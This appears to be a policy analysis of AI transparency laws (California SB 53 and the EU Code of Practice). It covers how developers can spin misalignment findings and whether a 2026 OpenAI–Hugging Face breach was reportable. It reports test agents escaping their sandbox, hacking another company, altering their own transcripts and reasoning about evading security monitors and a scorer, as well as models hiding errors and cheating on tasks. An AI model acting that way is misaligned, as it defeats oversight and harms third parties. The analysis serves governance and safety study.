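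| **Critical safety incidents** | Some categories did not depend on actual harm | Several of those categories now require harm |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Included contractors | Employees only |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million | $1 million |

The change to internal assessments matters most for misalignment findings, since developers make many of them before any customer uses the model. If the company in the example had kept its model for internal use, the earlier text would have made its assessment public, while the enacted law requires only a summary to the state.

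Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. While the bill was still pending, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it "watered-down" and described it as an attempt to carry out independent recommendations without alarming industry critics. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. A sceptic would take this as close to an admission that the law will do little to change how companies present their findings, since it asks them to continue what they are doing.

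The amendments left developers with more control over what the public reads, but the record doesn't show that anyone narrowed the bill to protect developers' ability to spin their findings. The governor had vetoed its predecessor a year earlier, so its supporters had reason to accept less detail to get it signed. Industry groups also failed to get much of what they wanted, including a 60-day period to correct violations before facing a penalty.

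### How the text permits it

SB 53's rules on published documents are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, and most forms of spin that comply with the law depend on one subdivision of that section.

Subdivision (a)(2) leaves the thresholds to the developer. In the example, a rate of 1.5% passes because the company set its threshold at 2%. Had it chosen 1%, the same three runs would have counted as a failure. The statute doesn't require the company to defend its number, or even to set one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, gives an example from Google DeepMind. One of the company's thresholds referred to AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of research progress. A later version replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability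 levels as "sharpened". Signatories of the European Code also choose their own tiers, and because at least one must lie above the model's current level, a provider can always truthfully report that its model is below the next tier.

Subdivision (a) also permits loose wording. A company that promised to act "as appropriate" could later decide whether the promise covered the three hidden errors, depending on which reading was convenient. Vagueness can help a company even when it didn't plan it. Fortune (2026) reported that when a watchdog accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaching its framework, the company rejected the watchdog's reading and called its own wording "ambiguous".

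A developer can also loosen a promise later, and the justification that subdivision (b)(2) requires needn't list what changed. Zhu traced individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next and checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of these changes and didn't mention 30% even in general terms. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

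These figures have some weaknesses. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent rechecks, and they disagreed most about whether an account had announced a change or only hinted at it. Zhu infers no intent to conceal, since the people who write a changelog may just like what they added. But the gap between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight revisions, and a single general justification would satisfy SB 53 in every one of them.

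Subdivision (c)(2) calls for summaries of assessments and results, so the company can choose which results to average. It could pool its 200 runs with 1,800 easier ones in which nothing went wrong and report hidden errors in 0.15% of runs. That figure would be true, but readers couldn't work out the original one from it. Companies expect to have this freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's framework under which published results "may be redacted or summarized where necessary", for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

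A developer can also relabel a finding as a flaw in the test. The definition of a critical safety incident in section 22757.11 excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible, because researchers who instruct a model to scheme shouldn't have to file a report when it does. But it gives the developer an incentive to describe borderline cases as artificial. The 200 runs were an evaluation, but they consisted of ordinary work, and nobody was trying to make the model hide anything. Whatever label the company uses, it must summarise the result in its transparency report, but it can add that "an unclear reporting instruction may have contributed", which makes the instructions look at fault. Sometimes that explanation is right, but outsiders can't tell without the instructions and the logs.

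A developer can also do the opposite and present the finding as a capability result. SB 53's thresholds concern what a model can do, so a report that follows the statute will have an obvious place for skill scores but not for conduct. A line such as "Completes and reports long engineering tasks: 98.5%" would fit into a table of those scores. The European Code makes this harder, at least in the version of the report that officials read, because it treats misalignment as a source of risk in its own right.

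Subdivision (f) requires developers to explain their redactions and keep the full text, but SB 53 provides no routine way for an official to check whether a redaction was necessary. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. Industry groups argued to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that developers shouldn't have to disclose confidential material or justify removing it. They had a point about security, since a full description of how staff caught the hidden errors might help somebody get a model past the same check.

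Redaction is nevertheless a poor way to spin a finding, because readers can see that something is missing and the developer has to account for it. An omitted fact leaves no mark and needs no explanation, so a company hoping to avoid attention would rather omit than redact. Under the Code, providers can remove material from the public summary of a European Model Report to protect safeguards or sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to mark what they removed.

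Subdivision (c)(3) lets a system card serve as the transparency report but doesn't specify where in the card the required material must go. The three hidden errors could appear on page 140, after a long account of the company's commitment to responsible development. Stanford Law School's gap analysis rates the volume of disclosure as strong, but finds no requirement in the law to check whether anybody understands it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting AI test results in a common format, warns that developers may treat a high score for complete documentation as proof of good testing, although such a score measures only the paperwork. The proposal calls this "safetywashing", or creating an appearance of safety without much of the substance.

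The developer can also choose when to disclose. Subdivision (c)(1) lets it publish the transparency report on the day it releases the model, and most companies would prefer to. Reporters are busy that day with demonstrations and benchmark scores, and few will have read the system card before they file their stories. After launch, the developer doesn't have to publish another report until it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and subdivision (a)(6) has each large developer explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A company that discovered the three hidden errors a week after release might not have to publish a new report for months. The European Code is stricter, because a signatory must update its Model Report when new evidence materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

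The last form of compliant spin is the careful hedge. The good-faith exemption in subdivision (e)(2) gives lawyers a reason to favour sentences about the company's beliefs over sentences about the model. "We have seen no evidence that the model conceals errors in ways that meaningfully increase catastrophic risk" would be very hard to prove false. Honest researchers also hedge, with good reason, since three cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%. Unlike the lawyer's sentence, their hedges include the numbers, so readers can see what is uncertain.

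### Findings as advertising

The developer in the example has so far mostly wanted to look safe, but a mandated report can also serve a company that wants to look powerful. Boasts in advertising are easy to make, and customers discount them. They are more likely to believe a warning in a report that the law requires, with penalties for misleading statements, and "our model is so capable that we had to restrict it" appeals to buyers who want capable models. Terms from the statute add to the effect, because a dull result sounds more exciting under a heading about catastrophic risk or loss of control.

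OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how an announcement can overstate a finding in a company's formal disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the company's risk scale. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High but did "not have definitive evidence" that it had reached that threshold. Altman's wording may have been an innocent simplification for a short post, but it made the model sound more formidable than the evidence did. The finding concerned capability, but a company could present evidence of deception in the same way, since a model that anticipates what its overseers will reject sounds clever.

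Publicity is rarely the only reason a company reports alarming results, because those results cost it money. When OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had hit a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, it also paused some internal work on the model, and according to Fortune (2026) the stronger security required "substantial engineering work". Inventing a danger would be an expensive way to advertise. It would be cheaper for a company to report a real danger and use its dramatic side as marketing.

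A company can also use a report to advertise its honesty. The company that publishes its three hidden errors in detail may win more trust than a rival that writes "within the limits", even if the rival's model hides errors less often. Or readers may draw the opposite conclusion and punish the candid company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed a version of this problem in the voluntary system cards that preceded the law, which varied so much in depth that some models could falsely appear safer or better than others. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such documents but doesn't require them to be equally detailed, so readers can still be misled in either direction.

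### What a public record makes easier to challenge

Defenders of the laws can concede nearly all of this and still prefer a slanted statement to silence. Once a company publishes a claim, critics can quote it, check it against its date and compare it with rivals' documents. Brookings makes this point when it describes SB 53's purpose as turning voluntary commitments into accountability that others can evaluate, monitor and enforce. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it also argued that without a legal requirement, competition could push developers to cut back the disclosures they were already making.

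The reply is strongest on self-set thresholds and loose frameworks. A vague threshold looks worse next to a rival's precise one. A watchdog could challenge OpenAI because the company had published its framework, and calling the wording "ambiguous" was itself a small embarrassment. Published frameworks also let Zhu measure unannounced changes. But they don't always stay available. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, and three known versions could not be recovered. Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier texts of the framework it wrote to comply with the new laws, so readers could see its list of changes but couldn't check it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep superseded frameworks online. Zhu recommends that regulators require a list of every material change and its direction, which would be a simple fix.

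Publication also helps against bad timing and dramatic announcements, since anyone can compare a report's date with the date of a release, or a chief executive's post with the system card. Long reports hide errors less effectively than they used to. Zhu used language models to help trace 710 commitments through dozens of dense documents, and a reader with the same tools can find errors buried on page 140 in a minute. Hedged statements are harder to attack at first, but easier to test if the company later contradicts them.

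The law mostly doesn't constrain summaries, labels and redactions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which discusses models that anyone can download, suggests that selective disclosure is harder to sustain if a developer's account of a model must agree with its usage policy and licence, and that outside audits can strengthen the check. California has a rough equivalent, because a developer's framework, transparency report and confidential summaries to the state ought to be consistent. But the same company writes all three and can keep them consistent by omitting the same facts from each. Comparing companies doesn't help much either when one reports accuracy, another reports hidden errors and a third reports that it met its own standard. An outsider would need the logs of the three runs to test the 98.5% figure or the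 suggestion that an unclear instruction was to blame, and SB 53 gives the public no right to see them.

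## The case that mandatory reporting discourages looking for problems

Pessimists about the new laws expect companies to respond by running fewer tests. If a company has to report the problems it learns about, it can avoid that duty by not looking for them. This strategic ignorance doesn't require the company to lie, redact or spin its findings, because it has few findings to report.

### When a test stops being worth its cost

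Suppose a developer can pay $1 million for a test that has a 0.2 chance of revealing that a model deceives its overseers. Knowing about the problem is worth $10 million to the company, which can then fix the model before customers run into trouble. Having to report it costs $8 million, mostly from lost sales and attention from regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers, since the paperwork is cheap.

Without a reporting duty, the test has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than it costs, so the company runs it. With the duty, a discovery is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the expected benefit falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the company doesn't run the test. If the company would have kept a bad result quiet without the duty, the public learns nothing in either case, but with the duty, nobody fixes the model either.

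The table shows how other rules change the decision.

| Rule | Net gain from testing | Net gain from not testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No duty to report** | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 | Company tests and may keep quiet |
| **Duty to report** | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 0 | Company doesn't test |
| **Duty to report, with an expected penalty of 1 for not testing** | −0.6 | −1 | Company tests and reports |
| **Duty to report, but reporting costs only 4** | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 | Company tests and reports |
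| **Duty to report and duty to test** | −0.6 | Illegal | Company tests and reports |

A penalty works here if its expected value is above 0.6. If the authorities catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 6. Reducing the cost of honest reporting works once that cost is below 5. A duty to test works only if the law also defines what counts as a test. Otherwise the company could run a token test that costs 0.1 and has a 1% chance of finding anything, and lose 0.08 instead of 0.6.

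By the same arithmetic, a company would first drop the tests least likely to find a problem. Without a reporting duty, it will pay for any test at this price that has more than a 10% chance of finding the problem, but the duty raises that threshold to 50%. The company would keep checking for problems it strongly suspects and give up exploratory work, which is how researchers find unexpected behaviour.

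The example leaves out the value of a clean result to the company. If that value is more than 0.75, perhaps because customers like to see clean results, the test is worth running even with the duty to report. So the pessimists' prediction is most plausible for obscure tests, where a clean result would not impress anyone.

### What the economic models predict

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly for ordinary products. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines what firms learn and disclose when learning is free. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that each face a cost to find out how much harm their product does. Consumers in this model can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or never looked, so unravelling stops partway, as it does when some AI developers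 are untested.

In the model, a mandate reduces testing because it makes a test worth less to the firm. In an invented example that fits the model, a firm earns 64 if consumers know its product is low-risk, 16 if they know it is high-risk, and 36 if they think the risk is average, and the two levels of risk are equally likely. Under a mandate, a firm that doesn't test earns 36, and a firm that tests earns either 64 or 16, which averages 40, so a test is worth 4. Without the mandate, if two-thirds of firms test, those with bad results stay silent. Consumers then become suspicious of all silent firms, and a silent firm earns 25 whether or not it tested. A firm that tests earns either 64 or 25, which averages 44.5, so the test is worth 19.5.

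In general, if π(h) is a firm's profit when consumers expect harm h, a test under a mandate is worth the average of π(h), minus π(average h). This value is positive, so some firms still test. But it is lower than under voluntary disclosure, because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and consumers no longer suspect untested firms of hiding one.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. A mandate shows consumers every bad result that firms have, whereas voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and so to more published good results. But they also show that when demand is linear, a test under a mandate is worth only half as much to the firm as to society, so firms will test too little. The loss from too little testing may be even greater for AI, because a firm in their model that discovers a danger can change its price but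 can't repair the product, while an AI developer can often retrain a system or restrict what it does.

They also find that the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers then expect compensation, so they don't need to know the risk. This result applies poorly to catastrophic risk, because the victims could be people who never bought the product and the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

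Earlier work is more favourable to mandates. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may keep quiet gather more information than is socially optimal, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Some testing only helps a seller find good news to advertise, so a fall in testing isn't always a loss. But according to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, this result holds when sellers and buyers start out equally informed. When sellers already know more than buyers, a mandate no longer gives the best outcome. Even before formal testing, AI developers know much more about their models than their customers do.

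### Why the US laws leave room for ignorance

SB 53 resembles the second row of the table. It requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, but sets no minimum number or difficulty for those assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it doesn't consider them important. That is a little too strong, because the statute lists topics that a framework must address, though a developer could address them thinly. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act as it stood before legislators removed its deployment ban.

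In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that companies have an incentive to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if they have to report only when they carry one out and the law sets no minimum for it. Their point is about reporting laws in general, but it applies well to SB 53's transparency report requirement.

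Incident reports also depend on what a developer knows. Even in New York and Illinois, where the deadline starts running once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, the developer must first learn the facts that would support that belief. It will learn little if it keeps few records of how its unreleased models behave.

All three states exclude deception from incident reporting if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. An engineer who deliberately provokes a model into deceiving its developer in such an evaluation doesn't create a reportable incident, but an engineer who reads the logs of ordinary work might find one. The duty to report incidents therefore discourages routine monitoring more than it discourages deliberate experiments.

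The state laws do discourage ignorance somewhat, since large developers must run the tests they promise in their frameworks and an empty transparency report would stand out. A company that doesn't look for problems also risks having outsiders find them. Arnold and Llerena cite a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A company that hadn't checked for such behaviour would then have to explain both the behaviour and its failure to check. This risk is much smaller for models that are never released outside the company.

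Arnold and Llerena describe an incentive but don't accuse any developer of acting on it. It would be hard to prove that one had, because a test that nobody ran leaves no result to leak, and companies also skip tests for ordinary reasons such as cost and deadlines.

### The European duty to test

The European Code of Practice comes closer to the last row of the table. Samwald and colleagues list the risks that every signatory must analyse, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories commit to testing for each of these risks with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. They also run lighter checks throughout a model's life, at points they define by time, computing power or stage of development.

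A token test would breach several of the Code's commitments on adequate testing. Evaluators need relevant qualifications, such as three years' work in the field, and enough staff and computing power. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its written reasoning. For most risks, the Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable length for testing. Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it qualifies for an exemption or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.

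Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose what they find. In practice, regulators know too little to do this, and the minimums they set can be narrow. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't test whether the smoke is toxic. Evaluators of misalignment have a harder job because they don't yet agree on an equivalent of the brake test. A "state-of-the-art" requirement can rise as methods improve, but it leads to arguments over what the term means at any given time.

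A minimum testing requirement should also be demanding. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz showed that when sellers choose how to test their own products, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Raising the standard for a pass could give buyers better information. If a law required one misalignment test and let each developer choose it, many developers would probably pass easily.

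The Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one brings back part of the problem. To qualify for a given risk, a model must score no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for harm to arise, and there must be no "known differences" that could foreseeably make the new model riskier. A signatory that hasn't studied whether its new model is more deceptive knows of no such difference. The Code tells signatories to leave a wide safety margin for what they don't know, but the signatory is the first to judge whether it has done so.

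Europe also makes honest reporting less risky for developers. The AI Office keeps Model Reports confidential, so a bad result needn't frighten customers, and the Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could go further by letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, so that nobody is punished for finding problems. Companies would have little anonymity in California, where Stanford Law School counted only five large frontier developers. Secrecy also leaves developers freer to describe the result more favorably to the public.

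### Reporting by the calendar

A report tied to a release is due while staff are rushing to launch and a worrying result could delay them. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and similar organisations have argued that periodic reports would save time and remove the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. If half the reporting cost of 8 came from disruption to the launch, moving the report to a fixed date would cut that cost to 4 and make the test worth running again.

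Periodic reports also suit the risks better. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) points out that testing just before release does nothing about a model that pursues unintended goals while its developer is using it internally. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and disclose how they manage risks from unreleased models.

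The drawback is that a model may be in use for weeks before the next report. Until then, readers have to treat results from the previous model as evidence about the new one, which is reliable only while models change slowly. The European Code avoids this problem by requiring a report at release as well as regular updates.

SB 53 already requires periodic confidential summaries on internal use, but these cover only assessments the developer has made. A company that assessed nothing would report that on schedule. A fixed schedule reduces the disadvantage of testing and helps the state notice when a company hasn't tested, but it still needs a minimum standard for the tests.

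### Lawyers and alignment research

Developers publish much of their alignment research in papers and blog posts that no law requires. SB 53's false-statement clause can apply to these too, so a cautious company will want a lawyer to read them first. The lawyer has an incentive to advise against publishing, since that avoids the risk of a penalty for a misleading paper. The reader who objected to the clause in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* had a similar worry, but that is an opinion about incentives, not evidence that a lawyer has held back any particular paper.

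The legal risk is also narrower than it sounds. The clause should mostly not cover research on small models that scientists train to study deception, because these aren't frontier models. A paper that gives its methods and numbers is easier to defend as reasonable than an offhand remark in an interview. If lawyers do discourage research, the effect should be greatest in papers about a company's main products, especially in researchers' interpretations of their results, which are often what outsiders most need.

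Legal advice could do more damage inside the company. Since internal memos can undermine a claim of good faith, lawyers may tell staff to avoid words like "deception". Staff who can't describe a problem plainly will find it harder to persuade colleagues to investigate it. Drafts showing what lawyers removed would be much better evidence of this than a fall in the number of published papers, since companies also withhold research to keep it from competitors.

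### Whether required reports replace voluntary ones

A required minimum might also become the most that companies will publish. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, studied firms that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose bad news. In their model, this risk leads firms to disclose less good news, because investors can take silence as a good sign. An AI developer might similarly stop publishing detailed evidence for its clean results once readers assume that the law would have forced it to disclose anything bad. Outsiders would then lose the methods and data they need to judge the tests. But Marinovic and Varas also find that stricter law may be an efficient way to get more information to investors overall, so a mandate can displace some voluntary disclosure without being a failure.

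Displacement could also affect private conversations with officials. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier developers, describes companies informally telling government agencies about new capabilities or early findings from internal testing. The Forum warns that confusing this sharing with formal incident reporting could harm the collaborative safety culture that the sharing is meant to support. The Forum's members would benefit from keeping these exchanges voluntary, but the concern is reasonable. A company that thinks an early conversation could later count as proof of when it discovered an incident will wait until its lawyers are ready.

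Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and a mandate that covers both reduces that disadvantage. Voluntary disclosure has also continued since SB 53 took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of a security breach by its own models that the state laws arguably didn't require it to report.

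## Which incidents must be reported: the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed the models to do either. A California official later said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, while a legal scholar concluded that the European rules did. They could both be right, because the two laws define a reportable incident very differently.

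### The four kinds of critical safety incident

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of event in its definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

| Critical safety incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
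| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

The deception category is the only one that can cover a misalignment finding before anyone is hurt, and people often overlook it. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing held after the breach, describes the law as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also omits the deception category.

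A report to California's Office of Emergency Services needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

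### Serious incidents in Europe

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice, sorts serious incidents by their consequences and sets a deadline for each group.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
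| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. A reasonable suspicion is enough. Companies also have to look for incidents, for instance by following media and police reports.

The initial report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause, covering the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

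On November 4, 2025, the European Commission published a template with fields for this information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

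### The breach and its aftermath

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It ran tens of thousands of copies, or agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They found a way to leave each other messages, pooled their work and reached the internet. Starting on July 11, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly, did the rest.

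On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate unusual activity on the company's network. They connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that its models were responsible.

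The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. On July 30, it announced that Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. Meta later disclosed incidents of its own, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told two California Assembly committees at their August 10 hearing that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The attorney general has since announced an investigation into the breach.

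On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a long blog post. The same day, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published the results of an outside investigation they had done at OpenAI's request.

### Did the breach count as deception?

Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could have made the breach reportable in California. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the category's conditions and found it uncertain whether the breach met each one. The reports published in August change some of their conclusions.

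**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** In July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena thought that using stolen information to cheat on a developer's test might be deception, but that the agents might simply have used every available means to finish a task. The outside investigators then found clear attempts at concealment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that at least 20% of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, though all the alterations found were small tests.

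The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They very rarely wrote about deceiving people. But OpenAI relies on automated tools to observe thousands of agents, so fooling those tools seems to count as deceiving OpenAI.

**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, which were supposed to keep them isolated. But they did so mostly by exploiting software flaws, which isn't obviously deceptive. Their most elaborate deception was aimed at a scorer, which grades a test and arguably controls nothing. The agents imagined that the scorer checked how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's scorer never did.

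A company could therefore argue that the agents' deception played no part in subverting controls. But the statute covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, which describes a purpose and doesn't require success. The investigators also found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including some of OpenAI's. Those cases come closest to meeting both conditions.

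**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking on assigned tasks inside a closed environment. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI didn't design it to make the models deceive the company or attack a real one.

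Arnold and Llerena thought **materially increased catastrophic risk** was the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage somewhat, and a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of 50 deaths. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. The breach involved both and fell short of the definition only in scale.

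OpenAI's own description may be the best evidence that the breach met this condition. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents. A regulator could quote those statements if OpenAI claimed the incident showed no increase in risk. Developers who don't want to report an incident therefore have a reason to describe it mildly, especially in the first days, while they are still deciding how to classify it.

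The August evidence supports a reasonable argument that the breach was reportable, and it seems to weaken Snow's conclusion. He spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings about the altered transcripts. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't show which of the law's conditions the breach failed to meet.

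The order of events also illustrates a flaw that Arnold and Llerena had identified in the definition in July. A reporting law is supposed to give officials the details they need to judge whether a model deceived its developer or increased catastrophic risk. Under the definition, the developer must instead answer those questions before it has to report anything. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm, and would cover events that are unexpected or that reveal a security failure. They think this is reasonable because the reports are brief.

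### Did it count as a serious incident?

The Code's five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers seems to fit easily. The developer doesn't have to decide whether its model was deceptive, and there is no exception for tests. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on July 20, an initial report was due by July 25.

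The Code gives priority to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which focuses on outcomes. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises these as death, serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A cyberattack isn't on the list, so a lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face breach counts as a serious incident only if it also caused one of these outcomes, such as serious damage to property.

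It is also unclear whether the rules apply to a model that its developer never released. Under the Code, the reporting duty applies throughout a model's life, and a company's own use of a model counts as use. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

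On July 21, OpenAI called the unnamed model "pre-release". A week later, it said the model was a research prototype "never intended for public release". The new description may simply be accurate, but it also gave OpenAI a better argument that the model falls outside the Act.

GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement weakens that argument. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but some of Sol's agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face and made it public. Since the Code covers even indirect involvement, Sol's part might make the breach reportable whatever the status of the other model.

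Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A likely example is an escape that staff stop before it reaches another company, which the Code would class as a near miss (a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't). The same applies to the episode in which the invented company's model paused its monitor in 12 of 400 tasks. Because it harmed nobody, none of the Code's four categories would cover it, though California's deception category could in principle.

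Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. An informal briefing may not include everything that a formal report must. In October, the AI Office asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts still dispute whether the Act applies.

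### How the accounts changed

The table compares OpenAI's first statement with its August blog post and with the outside report.

| | OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI, August 26 | Wijk and colleagues, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main model** | "Even more capable pre-release model" | Internal research model, not intended for release | "Highly-persistent" internal model; about 95% of the agents |
| **Agents' aim** | To obtain the test's solutions | To find solutions and satisfy a grader they had imagined | Mainly to learn how to fool the scorer |
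| **Cooperation** | Not mentioned | A message board and a "swarm" that divided up work | About 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| **Tampering with transcripts** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | About 7% of transcripts altered in places |
| **Detection** | OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" | Alert on July 19; a team had seen early signs in late May | Outside the agreed scope |
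| **Agents' scruples** | Not mentioned | Several examples of agents refusing or objecting | Scruples rarely changed what agents did |

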